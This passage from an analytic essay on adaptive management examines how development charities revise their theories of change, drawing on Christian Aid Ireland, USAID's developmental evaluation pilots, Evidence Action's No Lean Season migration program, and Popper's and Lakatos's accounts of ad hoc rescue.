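Christian Aid Ireland, a charity, adopted Strategy Testing in 2017 for a five-year program on human rights, violence and gender equality. The program worked through more than 30 local organizations in seven countries or territories, including Colombia, Angola and Zimbabwe. *Learning to make a difference* (Booth, Balfe and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year. Each local partner reviewed its theory of change with Christian Aid staff in a session of up to a day, using changes collected through outcome harvesting as evidence. The staff took over reporting against the donor's targets so that partners could concentrate on learning.

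Christian Aid improved the template by requiring partners to write down how they would know whether a strategy was working and on what basis they would change it. Under the guidance, partners were to look for the change they had assumed would happen, rather than check whether they had carried out their activities.

Even so, most of the first year's revisions were responses to new circumstances. Only a few partners changed course because their theory was failing. In Colombia, Corambiente had been working with an association of highland residents to agree on rules for farming and mining. Within six months it became clear that a mining company had co-opted the association, so Corambiente turned instead to the local authorities in six communities. In Angola, Omunga tried to persuade people who had received government housing to share it with others in need. When they refused, Omunga began pressing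 the government to include families living in tents in its housing plans.

Such changes were rare partly because many local organizations exist to do one kind of work. Oxfam's *What is different about how INGOs do Adaptive Management/Doing Development Differently?* points out that it is very hard for a group that specializes in monitoring budgets to say that budget monitoring isn't working.

The partners liked the method. In a survey reported by Gray and Carl (2022) in *The Difference Learning Makes*, 72 percent called adaptive programming the most useful approach to managing a program they had used. But most partners held sessions only once a year, which was too infrequent. Staff forgot how the method worked between sessions, and they spent so much of the day reviewing the past year that they had little time to design anything new. Many theories of change were also so vague that partners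 could change what they did without revising them, which left little record of what they had learned.

### The team as judge of its own theory

The main weakness of Strategy Testing is that the people who wrote the theory and acted on it also judge whether it is right, often from their own impressions. Ladner considers this an advantage, because staff learn things from conversations that no indicator would show. Cole and colleagues report that successful teams treated informal advice and personal impressions as enough evidence to change a strategy.

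That can be reasonable when a change takes few resources and is easy to reverse. It is riskier when a team is deciding whether to drop or keep a major line of work. In Ulaanbaatar, the team had long suspected that waste companies had conflicts of interest with the district governments. It considered this confirmed when a former city employee said that district politicians chaired many of the publicly owned companies. The claim may well be true, but it came from one person, and the team could presumably have checked it against the companies' records.

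The regional team is only a partial safeguard. It can spot a gap in the logic, but it mostly sees what the country team chose to write down. It also divided the money among programs and favored those making the most progress, which gave teams a reason to sound optimistic. Nixon and colleagues concede that the timeline was not robust or objective enough to be a program's main source of monitoring data. The charity could reduce the problem by asking its critical friend to bring evidence that no one on the staff had collected, such as the clinics' stock records or an interview with a finance official. Evidence from the people a program serves can help too. Consulting communities prompted between a third and a half of the improvements that Gray and Carl collected.

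The published accounts show that teams changed their programs, but this is not evidence that the changes improved results. In the foundation's internal survey, all 11 respondents found the method useful, and about seven said it had made their program work quite or very differently. Cole and colleagues looked for what the more successful programs had in common but defined success partly by how fully a program had adopted the flexible approach, so a program could count as more successful simply for working the way the foundation wanted.

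Gray and Carl, who advised the Christian Aid program while studying it, offer better evidence. In Zimbabwe, for example, a partner was training residents to monitor the environmental effects of mining, but traditional leaders, some paid by mining companies, kept people from taking part. The partner began training the leaders too, and participation rose. This makes it plausible that the review helped. But an Irish donor representative told Gray and Carl, "we don't really know whether it works," and they acknowledge that they had no comparison group and only weak records linking particular lessons to better results.

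Researchers are following three large aid programs in the Pacific that say they manage adaptively, but their first paper, LSE's *What have we learned from setting up large-scale adaptive management programmes?* (2025), covers only how the programs started. A trial would be difficult. Christian Aid Ireland, for example, could have randomly assigned partners to hold sessions every quarter or once a year. But with 15 partners in each group and about half of them succeeding, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 18 percentage points (√(0.5 / 15)), so the trial could detect only a very large benefit.

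The foundation could use its own reviews to get some evidence more cheaply on whether its revisions improve its theories. Whenever a team revised its theory, it could write down what it would expect to see by the next session under the old version and under the new one. After a few years, the regional team could count how often the new version's predictions had been more accurate.

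## Developmental evaluation: an evaluator inside a program that is still being invented

A team can use Strategy Testing only if it has a working theory to review. Suppose the reminder charity now wants to vaccinate the children of brick-kiln workers, who move between kilns every few months. Text messages are little use because the parents keep changing phone numbers. Staff have some ideas, such as holding a clinic at each kiln on payday or giving families a record card that any nurse would accept. The health ministry, the kiln owners and the parents disagree about whose job it is to get the children vaccinated.

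In developmental evaluation, an evaluator joins a program team while the team is still working out what to do, and brings evidence to its decisions as they come up.

### Creating, improving and judging a program

The American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton came up with the term "developmental evaluation" during an argument. *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* (Patton, 2010) describes his five-year contract with a program that trained community leaders in rural Minnesota. The first half was for formative evaluation, which helps staff improve a model, and the second half was for summative evaluation, which judges whether the model works and whether to continue or expand it. When the second half began, Patton told the staff that they could make no more changes, because otherwise he could not tell what had caused the results.

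The staff refused because immigrants were moving into the area, the internet was arriving, and each new group of trainees needed something different. The director asked whether formative and summative evaluation were all that evaluators had to offer, and Patton improvised a third option. The work went on for more than six years, with a new evaluation design each year and no final report.

| Evaluation | Purpose | What the charity might ask |
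|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Create a program, or keep adapting one as conditions change | How could we reach the kiln workers' children at all? |
| Formative | Improve an existing model | Should the text messages go out one day before the appointment or three? |
| Summative | Judge a settled model | Do the messages raise attendance enough to justify another year? |

Formative and developmental evaluation both lead to changes, but in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Evaluation for the Way We Work*, Patton points out that a developmental change need not be an improvement. If a kiln closes and its workers move to a construction site, the charity will move its clinic there too, and the new clinic may be no better than the old one.

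### Complexity, and why a fixed model has to exist before anyone can test it

Patton describes a complex system as one with many parts that affect one another and with nobody in control. A social program works in a complex environment when people are unsure what would solve the problem and the main parties disagree about how to proceed. The kiln program meets both conditions, unlike the text-message program, which meets neither.

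Patton lists six traits of complex systems. Small actions can have large effects, patterns emerge that nobody intended, and interactions can change quickly. People adapt to one another, the parts of the system evolve together, and nobody can know the results in advance. For example, a police task force might change its tactics against a new gang, which then changes its own in response, so a plan written at the start would soon be out of date.

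Almost any program can be called complex, so a team should specify what it is unsure about. The charity knows that the vaccine works, but not how to get it to children at the kilns.

A summative test measures the effect of one particular approach. Suppose the charity tries three approaches in turn, with 200 children each, and 30, 30 and 45 percent of them get their next vaccine on time, compared with 30 percent without any program. An evaluator who pooled the results would report a rise of 5 points, which describes none of the three approaches and gives another district nothing to copy. If the charity had instead kept its first approach unchanged for two years, it would have learned very precisely that this approach doesn't work.

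Evaluators can sometimes test the practice of adapting a program as it runs. They could choose kilns at random, send the team to those kilns with permission to change anything, and compare them with the other kilns after two years. The result would show whether the team was worth its cost, but not which of its methods to use elsewhere.

### The evaluator's work

The evaluator attends the team's meetings, reads its emails and asks what the team is assuming in each proposal. A payday clinic, for instance, will work only if parents bring their children to the kiln that day and the owner lets a nurse in. McDonald (2016) describes evaluators using both data and program logic (in effect, a theory of change) in this work.

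The evaluator then gathers whatever evidence they can before the decision. Patton says "real time" feedback typically takes a day or two, and at most a couple of weeks. That is long enough to visit two kilns and count families, but not to run a trial.

Next, the evaluator may write an options memo. DEPA-MERL's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2020), a report by the consortium that piloted the approach for the US aid agency USAID, describes these memos as short summaries of findings and possible changes, with the resources each change would need. The team decides, and the evaluator records what changed and why. An entry in the charity's log might read:

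> June 3. We moved the clinic from payday to the weekly rest day. On the last two paydays, only 9 of 40 families stayed to see the nurse, because most left for the market. We expect at least 20 of 40 on the next rest day.

The last sentence turns the change into a small hypothesis that staff can check on the next rest day.

### Family Care First in Cambodia

USAID's first pilot was with Family Care First, a network of nearly 50 organizations that tried to move children from Cambodia's orphanages into families. According to DEPA-MERL's *Developmental Evaluation Case Overview*, two organizations led the network. Save the Children managed grants and gave technical help. The Global Alliance for Children was the "backbone", meant to raise private money, coordinate the members and build a shared system for measuring results.

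The pilot ran from November 2016 to March 2018, and a full-time evaluator lived in Cambodia for its last 15 months. The evaluator and the members chose the questions together. They first asked what the lead organizations' roles were and how well they performed them. Later questions covered the network's place in Cambodian child protection and how Save the Children could handle a larger role.

DEPA-MERL's *Developmental Evaluation Pilot Family Care First in Cambodia* (2018) lists the evidence on the first question. Over about four months, 14 members completed an assessment of the network, the evaluator interviewed 14 others, and he spent 235 hours in meetings, calls and workshops. In May 2017 his report recommended that Save the Children take over the Global Alliance's main roles in the country. These were the main changes that followed:

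| Change | Recorded reason |
|---|---|
| USAID moved the Global Alliance's roles in Cambodia to Save the Children (October 2017) | Members were confused about who did what, and the evaluator concluded that the Global Alliance lacked the technical capacity to coordinate them |
| Quarterly meetings became "Learning Summits", where members discussed problems as well as progress (October 2017) | Members wanted to learn from one another |
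| The network began holding meetings in the provinces (September 2017) | Members there thought it was too centered on the capital |
| Khmer went on the large central screen and English on smaller ones at the sides (February 2018) | Khmer speakers were taking too little part |
| Monthly two-hour meetings gave way to half-day sessions every two months (from April 2018) | Members were traveling to the capital for short meetings that were often about administration |

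These changes seem sensible, but they all concern how the organizations worked together. The theory behind the network was that better coordination would put more children in families, and the shared measurement system that might have tested this never appeared.

### The evidence that the evaluation caused the changes

Researchers at the University of Michigan's William Davidson Institute, a member of the consortium, used outcome harvesting to study the pilot. DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Family Care First in Cambodia Developmental Evaluation* (2018) reports 17 outcomes, drawn from monthly interviews with the evaluator. None is a change in the number of children living with families. The researchers counted products as outcomes, so one of the 17 is the evaluator's own report.

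The researchers checked 11 of the 17 outcomes with eight people whom the evaluator had helped to choose, who fully confirmed six and partly confirmed five. In one case, the researchers had to reword the outcome to say that the evaluation had contributed to it and was not its only cause. In another, the evaluator had documented a problem that others already knew about. All three outcomes that the researchers had rated as large were only partly confirmed.

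The evidence is better for some of the smaller changes. DEPA-MERL records that the evaluator suggested the name "Learning Summit" and helped write the job description for a new knowledge-sharing specialist. These details are specific enough that they would be hard to explain if nobody had listened to him, as with the errors that the ministry copied from the charity's report.

The transfer of roles also matched his recommendation, but its timing has another possible explanation. When the report came out, USAID's staff in Cambodia had no authority to act on it. They could act in October because responsibility for the grant had moved from Washington to their office. One person interviewed thought the evaluation had made a necessary change "happen sooner", which seems about right. The transfer probably depended on an official having the authority to make it, but that official might have moved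 more slowly without the report.

The Global Alliance agreed with most of the recommendations but said it would not act on any until a high-level review was in place. That fall, its board closed the whole organization. Some interviewees guessed that the evaluation had hastened the decision, but the researchers say the evaluation's contribution is unknown.

### The pilot that never got past start-up

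USAID also tried the approach in one of its large Washington bureaus. A government shutdown delayed the work, many staff left, and the agency was reorganizing. Leaders had other priorities, and DEPA-MERL reports that the people involved never engaged seriously. One of them said nobody was going to focus on "piloting something new" at a time like that.

This was an implementation failure, so it doesn't show whether an embedded evaluator would have been useful there. It does show that a program in turmoil is not necessarily a good candidate for developmental evaluation. The bureau's circumstances were changing fast, but its staff had little room to change the program in response.

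The consortium's survey should also be read with this failure in mind, because it left out the bureau and covered only the Cambodian pilot and another with teams at USAID's innovation lab. Of the 26 respondents, 22 said they would recommend developmental evaluation to other organizations. The report's summary puts this figure at 96 percent, but that is the share who wanted to continue using it in their own organizations (25 of 26, seven of them with changes).

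### Independence and cost

An evaluator who works with a team every day will hear about problems that a visitor would miss, but may also become friends with some of the staff. In Cambodia, DEPA-MERL found that some members thought the evaluator would favor Save the Children's staff because he ate lunch with them. Save the Children was willing to include him fully, while the Global Alliance copied him only on some less important emails. He later recommended giving much of the Global Alliance's work to Save the Children. This may well have been the right advice, but a biased evaluator would have recommended it too.

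USAID's position made this harder. It paid for both the network and the evaluation, and the evaluator was studying its conduct along with everyone else's. USAID had to approve most of his reports before members could see them. Organizations that received bad news began sharing less with him. Across the pilots, a few people tried to discredit an evaluator after hearing negative findings.

The consortium's main safeguard was a group of outside colleagues who helped the evaluator analyze data and reminded him when things were "getting personal". This should help with day-to-day judgment, but for a decision as large as removing a lead organization, a second evaluator with no ties to either side should also check the evidence.

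The approach is also expensive. One senior USAID official called an embedded evaluator "a luxury". In the Cambodian survey, half of the 14 respondents didn't know whether the evaluation was cost-effective. The few USAID staff who compared its cost-effectiveness with that of traditional evaluation gave it an average of 1.5 out of 5, where 3 meant "about the same". Eight of the 12 people who named a weakness mentioned the timing of feedback, which is worrying because the method is meant to provide evidence quickly.

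Sharing an evaluator reduces the cost, but one team at the innovation lab noticed that its evaluator had less time for the team as others joined. A full-time evaluator could easily cost more than the $20,000 a year that the reminder charity spends on messages. The charity might hire one for two days a week during the first six months at the kilns, when the team will make most of its decisions.

### Rigor and judgment

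Developmental evaluation prescribes no particular method. Patton argues that people should judge any evaluation by its usefulness and by whether anyone actually uses it. But people can use a false finding as readily as a true one. Patton also cites research on business executives, which found that how they interpreted their environment mattered more for performance than how accurate their data were. This supports discussing findings carefully, but it does little to reassure a team that has almost no data.

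A better standard for how much evidence the team needs is how easily it could reverse the decision, as in Strategy Testing. A count of 40 families is enough evidence to move a clinic to another day, but not to open clinics at every kiln in the country.

A team can also use the label "developmental evaluation" to avoid being judged, because no result can count against a team that can change both its program and its criteria for success. Patton asked the Minnesota director when he wanted a summative evaluation, and the director answered "never" if it meant standardizing the program. Patton also writes that the criteria for what is desirable may be "always subject to change".

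Patton replies that people driven by a vision hold themselves to account more strictly than any funder would, so funders should accept serious inquiry and learning as accountability. This is his weakest reply, because a funder can't easily tell serious inquiry from a well-written account of it, and children can still catch measles however much the team learns. He also warns innovators that resisting evaluation becomes harmful when it turns into resistance to "reality testing". His most convincing reply is the Minnesota example, where the foundation's board still had to decide regularly whether to keep paying, and used the evaluators' record of results when it did.

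The charity can make such decisions easier by letting the team change its methods but not its main measure. Every three months, someone outside the team could count how many kiln children are up to date with their vaccines, using the same procedure each time.

### When to move to a summative test

Patton allows for two paths. In the first, which Patton calls "preformative", a team develops an idea until it is ready for ordinary formative and then summative evaluation, especially if others might adopt it. In the second, described in Patton's *Adaptation through Developmental Evaluation*, the program keeps adapting. One example is a leadership course whose trainers expect to revise it for each new generation or technology.

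The charity is ready for a summative test when it has recently made only minor changes to the program and could write instructions that another team could follow. Even if it isn't ready, it needs a test before anyone makes a decision too expensive to base on quick evidence. Staff who enjoy inventing things may never feel ready, so the charity should set a deadline for the test at the start. This could be after 18 months or before it asks for money to expand, whichever comes first.

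The test has to use new families. Suppose the charity tries five versions with 100 children each, and none of them has any effect. On average, the best of the five will still appear to beat the usual 30 percent by about 5 points, purely by luck, so the same data can't prove that it works. The charity should instead stop changing the version it likes best, choose kilns by lot from those that had no part in developing it, and set the threshold before the test starts.

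A program that keeps changing can often hold its core fixed while the details vary. For example, the charity could commit to sending a nurse to every kiln once a month with vaccine and a list of the children, and let each local team choose the day and the place. It could then test the monthly visits for a year while the teams keep adapting the rest.

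## Deciding what to change: delivery, theory or goal

A summative test can show that a program failed without showing what to change. If the reminder charity's completion rate is still 60 percent after a year, at least one of its five links has probably failed, but the result does not show which one.

If staff had put each of the five independent links at 0.8, as before, the chance that at least one would break was 0.67. After the failure, the chance that any particular link broke is 0.30 (0.2 / 0.67), up from 0.20. If they had already lowered link 3 to 0.4, the chance that it broke is now 0.72, against 0.24 for each of the others. A team that has only the final result will therefore tend to blame whatever it suspected before. The physicist Pierre Duhem similarly argued in 1906 that scientists always test a group of assumptions together, so when an experiment contradicts a prediction, they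 know that something in the group is wrong, but not what.

### Five questions, in order

The charity can narrow this down by asking five questions in order. The early ones are usually easier to answer, and if the program never reached anyone, there is little point in asking whether the theory was right.

| Question | What the charity checks | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Did we deliver the program? | The phone company's record of messages | Delivery: correct the numbers and test again |
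| Did it reach the people it was for? | Whether the families who got messages were ones who tend to miss appointments | Delivery: choose families differently |
| Which link broke? | Whether parents read the messages, and why they stayed home | The theory, at that link |
| Did conditions change? | Floods, strikes, clinic closures | Nothing if the change was a rare event, the theory if it will recur |
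| Is the goal still right? | What children in the district now get sick from | The goal |

A comparison group keeps some changes in conditions from misleading the charity, but not all. If a flood keeps a tenth of all families home, attendance falls in both groups and the difference between them barely changes. But if it washes out the only road, parents who remembered can't get there either, so the difference disappears even though reminders would work in a normal year.

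The goal is worth reviewing even when a program works. If measles has become rare in the district and many infants are dying of diarrhea, the charity could be right about every link in its theory of change and still be spending its money badly.

### No Lean Season and its early trials

Each fall, farm laborers in the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh wait for the rice harvest with little work, just as food becomes more expensive. About a third of poor households send someone, almost always a man, to work elsewhere for a while. No Lean Season, a program of the charity Evidence Action, lent other households the bus fare so that they could do the same. Its theory had four main links:

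1. Staff offer loans to households that would otherwise send nobody.
2. Those households send someone.
3. The migrant finds work and earns more than he would have at home.
4. The money feeds his family during the hungry months.

Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, explain why people might need a subsidy to take a trip that makes money on average. Some families live so close to hunger that they can't risk losing the fare if the trip fails.

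The main results come from GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017) and *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023). Without an offer, between 34 and 40 percent of households sent a migrant.

| Trial | Offer | Share of eligible households offered it in each village | Rise in households sending a migrant |
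|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Loan or grant of about $8.50 | 14% | 22 points |
| 2014 | Grant of $13 | 14% | 25 points |
| 2014 | Grant of $13 | 70% | 40 points |
| 2017, original districts | Loan | All | 4 points (not significant) |
| 2018, original districts | Loan | All | 12 points |
| 2018, new districts | Loan | All | None |

The 2008 trial covered 1,900 households in 100 villages. Loans and grants worked about equally well. The researchers gave a third group only information, and 36 percent of those households sent a migrant, the same share as among households offered nothing. This is good evidence against the rival theory that families stay home because they don't know about work elsewhere.

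Consumption was 7 percent higher across all households offered money. If the whole gain went to the 22 percent who migrated because of the offer, their consumption rose by about 32 percent (7 / 0.22), in line with the 30 to 35 percent reported in VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017).

The 2014 trial covered 5,792 households in 133 villages and tested what would happen if many neighbors left at once. The effect was larger, and *Effects of Emigration on Rural Labor Markets* (Akram, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2017) found that farm wages in the villages also rose by 4.5 to 6.6 percent.

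A 2013 trial apparently failed to increase migration, and its results were not published. The researchers suspected that political unrest that year had caused the failure. GiveWell found this explanation plausible but had not investigated it thoroughly.

### From top charity to a null result

GiveWell researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In *Evidence Action — No Lean Season (March 2016 grant)* (2016), GiveWell warned that No Lean Season might run into new difficulties as it grew, and gave it a 15 percent chance of being a top charity in 2017.

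In November 2017 GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities and estimated that it was about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash. GiveWell expected the full-size program to increase migration by 80 percent as much as it had in the 2014 villages where most households had offers. A much larger trial was already under way, and waiting for it would have been safer. Its preliminary results came within a year.

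That trial covered a program offering loans to about 158,000 households and found no significant effect on migration, income or food. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* gives the researchers' three possible explanations. Staff might have lent to the wrong people, severe floods might have made 2017 a bad year, or the program might not work at that size for some other reason. GiveWell cut its 80 percent figure to 40 percent, which halved the program's estimated cost-effectiveness, and took the program off its top charity list in 2018. Evidence Action agreed, stopped raising money for the program, and used funds it already had to run another large trial.

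### Delivery or theory?

The program had a clear delivery problem in 2017, which *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) traces to a planning error. The program's managers expected 72,000 eligible households and set a target of about 40,000 loans, enough for 56 percent of them. That would cover the third of households that migrate every year anyway ("regular migrants") and the 22 percent that go only if they get a loan ("induced migrants"). Loan officers then found 150,000 eligible households. The planned number of loans was already registered with the government and could not be raised, so there were loans for only 27 percent. Nearly four in ten households that accepted an offer never got the money.

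The shortage of loans alone would have reduced the effect. If officers had lent at random among regular and induced migrants, about 40 percent of loans would have gone to induced migrants (22 / 55), and migration would have risen by about 11 points (27 × 0.4). If they had lent only to regular migrants, migration would not have risen at all. The measured rise of 4 points falls between these figures, but its margin of error runs from about −6 to 14 points, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from too few loans and how much from lending to the wrong people.

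There are signs that officers did lend to the wrong people. Regular migrants already plan to migrate and are likely to ask for loans first. Past migrants were overrepresented among the 2017 borrowers, unlike in the earlier trials. Officers went back to only 20 percent of the households that had first said they weren't interested. Of those they revisited, 60 percent accepted, though officers may have chosen the ones most likely to change their minds. Evidence Action called its explanation only a hypothesis, according to Apolitical.

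For 2018 it tested the hypothesis by dropping the loan target and telling officers to look for induced migrants. Lending rose to nearly 90,000 loans. Relative to the comparison villages, migration rose by 12 points in the original districts and not at all in the new ones. The program's own records would not have revealed that it was working less well than before, because about 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and migrated, almost exactly the figure for 2008.

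Mitchell and colleagues blame what they call delegation risk. Managers can't see which households are induced migrants, so they reward officers for making loans, and officers concentrate on the people most likely to borrow. Officers had no formal target in 2018, but one who made few loans was unlikely to keep the job. Only about half of eligible households remembered an offer. The researchers estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching regular migrants as induced ones.

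They also tested rival explanations. Villages that received no offers but were surrounded by areas with many loans did not send fewer migrants, so borrowers were not crowding out their neighbors. Changes in wealth and other household characteristics since 2008 would have lowered the effect by less than a point, and rainfall made little difference.

This case has two weaknesses. First, people who took a loan are more likely to remember being offered one, so memory is a poor measure of an officer's effort. Second, the estimate of effort assumes that the share of induced migrants had not changed since 2008. If fewer households now needed a loan to travel, that change would wrongly appear in the calculation as poor outreach.

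Delegation risk also doesn't explain why the loans had no effect in the new districts, where households resembled those in the original districts and were about as likely to remember an offer. The evidence therefore suggests that delivery was the main problem in the original districts. In the new ones, the assumption that bus fare keeps people at home may be wrong.

The later links got little testing at full scale because so few extra people migrated. Mobarak, Vernot and Kharel (2026), in *Remittance Frictions and Seasonal Poverty*, have since found a limit to the fourth link. In two districts of western Nepal, 79 percent of households send a migrant, but many migrants carry their earnings home by hand and arrive at harvest, after the hungry months. The researchers lent randomly chosen households about $90 during the lean season. These households had more secure food supplies and bigger rice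 harvests, and 98 percent of borrowers repaid the loan. The researchers infer that migrants have trouble sending money home early, though they did not test an easier way to send it. Late remittances don't explain the failure in Bangladesh, where families in the 2008 trial ate more during the lean season, but anyone copying the program elsewhere should first check when the money gets home.

### Evidence and opportunity cost in the closure

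Evidence Action closed the program in June 2019, before the 2018 results were in. That February, its staff had reported that the local partner told them government licenses for the program had been improperly granted and an official wanted a bribe to issue proper ones. Evidence Action ended the contract and hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators could not corroborate any bribe. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that the partner declined interviews and gave them incomplete financial records. The investigators also found that an Evidence Action employee had made a payment of about $400 against the charity's rules.

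None of this affects whether a bus fare helps a laborer feed his family, but it did change what continuing the program would require. Evidence Action estimated in *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* that it might need one or two years with a new partner just to get back to where it had been. It thought the same staff and money could do more good in its other programs, and it stressed that it was not saying migration subsidies don't work.

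Evidence Action chose to keep going in November 2018 despite the bad result. This was reasonable because it had a partner, which made another season and another trial fairly cheap. The evidence on migration was the same in June 2019, but Evidence Action no longer had a partner, and the evidence didn't justify the expense of continuing without one. A different organization with its own field staff in Rangpur could reasonably have continued on the same evidence.

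Evidence Action had expected the 2018 trial to determine the program's future, but it closed the program before that decision point. Closing early was justified because the plan had assumed a working partner. The charity also paid to finish the trial, so others can now use the results.

A separate event raised a question about the goal. In January 2019 a truck crushed a shelter at a brick kiln, killing 13 sleeping workers. Five came from households in the program, and four of them were between 15 and 17, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action says the accident did not drive its decision, and that data from three trials gave no evidence that the program increased underage migration. But a program that pays people to travel should judge its success by what happens to them as well as by income and food at home.

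### Single-loop and double-loop learning

In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described two ways organizations correct mistakes. In single-loop learning, people change what they do but keep their assumptions and goals. In double-loop learning, they change the assumptions and goals too. Argyris often illustrated single-loop learning with a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 degrees. Asking whether 68 is the right temperature is the start of double-loop learning.

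If No Lean Season had just hired more officers to make more loans, that would have been single-loop learning. Dropping the loan target was closer to double-loop learning, because Evidence Action stopped assuming that every loan helped a household. When it closed the program, it went further and asked whether migration loans were the best use of its staff. But the labels depend on which assumptions one treats as basic. Evidence Action kept its broader goal of improving hundreds of millions of lives, so someone could call even the closure single-loop. A team will usually learn more by writing down which assumption it changed than by arguing over the label.

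In an earlier book, *Theory in Practice* (1974), Argyris and Schön distinguished people's espoused theory, the one they say guides their actions, from their theory-in-use, the one an observer would infer from what they do. In 2018 the espoused theory was that officers should find people who would not otherwise travel. The theory-in-use was still that a good officer makes many loans, because officers kept their jobs by doing so. Funders can encourage such a gap. The Global Innovation Fund, for example, set a goal of at least 30,000 subsidies by the end of 2017, though it made further growth depend on the trial.

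Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat and so keep them from finding the cause of a problem. *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977) describes a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five employees had known the product was a failure six years before top management gave up on it. Middle managers softened the bad news as they passed it up, and nobody could easily discuss the softening because that would have meant accusing colleagues of hiding something.

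The problem in No Lean Season probably lasted through the 2017 season simply because nobody had the data to challenge a wrong assumption. Evidence Action could follow lending almost in real time, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018), but loan counts could not show who would have traveled anyway. The researchers had also kept their surveys separate from the program to test it under normal conditions, so they gave the officers no feedback.

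Once the data came in, Evidence Action had less reason than most to be defensive. It had promised to shut down programs that didn't work, and it had other programs to switch to, as Campbell recommended. A researcher at GiveWell, its main recommender, told NPR in *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019) that the admission "makes us trust them more." Other charities may not have these advantages. In The Economist's *Why an anti-poverty programme in Bangladesh failed*, Mobarak worries that some will instead avoid collecting data that might embarrass them.

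### Whether organizations can learn to do it

Argyris taught double-loop learning in seminars. Participants wrote out a difficult conversation from their own work in one column and what they had thought but not said in another, then discussed both with the group. Argyris reported that nearly all of them claimed to value open inquiry but acted to stay in control and avoid embarrassment. They quickly understood the alternative but had great trouble acting on it under pressure.

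The most detailed success story is in Argyris's *Knowledge for Action* (1993), which describes five years of work with the directors of a consulting firm. Using recordings of their meetings, Argyris reports that the directors learned to discuss subjects they had long avoided. The recordings are better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but Argyris taught the method, picked the examples and judged the results, and had no similar firm for comparison. More candid meetings also don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

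The evidence is stronger for a simpler practice, the debrief, in which people hold a structured discussion after a task. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who debriefed performed about 25 percent better on average than those who did not. But most of this research is about getting better at a set task, which is single-loop learning. Christian Aid Ireland's reviews come closer to a test of double-loop learning because they questioned partners' theories, and few of the first year's changes were made because a theory was failing.

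Researchers could test this better by training half of 60 program teams, chosen at random, and then giving all 60 a case file like the one for 2018, with excellent lending figures but disappointing results against a comparison group. They would count how many teams in each half questioned the theory or the measure of success and how many only proposed more loans. With 30 teams in each group, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Teams might also be more willing to question someone else's program than their own.

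Until there is such evidence, training seems less promising than the arrangements that helped Evidence Action change course. The reminder charity could keep a comparison group as it expands, plan and cost the mobile clinic as an alternative, and ask its donor now whether money left over from the messages could pay for the clinic.

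## Telling a disciplined revision from an excuse

After a program fails, its staff can nearly always save their theory by changing one of its assumptions. In 2018, for example, Evidence Action kept the idea that bus fare helps laborers travel but stopped assuming that every loan helped a household. That was a disciplined revision, meaning a recorded change that is based on evidence and leaves the new version testable. A charity that says its messages failed because parents "weren't ready" has also changed an assumption, but it has learned nothing from the failure.

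### Popper on ad hoc rescue

The philosopher Karl Popper did social work with the psychologist Alfred Adler as a young man in Vienna. In *Science* (1957), Popper recalls telling Adler in 1919 about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to see this ease as a weakness. The theory could explain both a man who tries to drown a child and a man who dies trying to save one by a need to prove that he dares to do it, so neither man's behavior was evidence for the theory.

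Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because observations could have refuted it. It predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have found them in their usual places. Popper thought that only risky predictions like this could support a theory, and that researchers should agree beforehand which observations would refute it.

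When a theory fails a test, its supporters can still rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory just to escape the result. Popper called this an ad hoc rescue and wrote that it is always possible but lowers the theory's scientific status. His main example was Marxism. Some of its early predictions were testable and turned out to be false, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree.

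Supporters can always find a way to rescue a theory, so its wording alone doesn't show whether they are treating it as a hypothesis. In a passage quoted in *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017), Popper argues that this depends on the methods people apply to the theory, and that they have to decide not to rescue it in this way. An organization can put that decision into practice by setting a decision point.

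### Lakatos on progressive and degenerating programs

A revision made to rescue a theory sometimes turns out to be right. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, which was also off course, but never found the planet. Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without one. Both revisions were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because each predicted a planet they could look for.

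Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, wanted a standard that would allow rescues like these. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he proposed judging a series of theories, each a revision of the last, instead of a single theory. A revision is theoretically progressive if it keeps what the old version got right and also predicts something new. It is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating. The Neptune revision passed both tests, but the Mercury revision was only theoretically progressive.

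The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a prediction counts as "new" only if neither the theory's earlier versions, nor rival theories, nor conventional wisdom would have led people to expect it. A charity's theory will rarely predict anything as surprising as an undiscovered planet, but its staff can still ask what the new version predicts that the old one did not.

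### Two revisions of the reminder program

Suppose the October results show that 51 percent of the families who got messages came to the measles appointment on time, against 50 percent of those who didn't. Nearly all the messages arrived, and parents read them. The difference is well below the threshold of 4 points, so the director stops the messages. The staff still have to decide what to believe, and two of them propose revisions:

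> The messages raised parents' awareness. Attendance will follow as awareness grows.

> Most families stay away because of the distance, not because they forget. If so, more families from the far villages should come on market days, when trucks run into town. A monthly mobile clinic should raise on-time attendance in those villages from 40 percent to at least 50 percent by next September.

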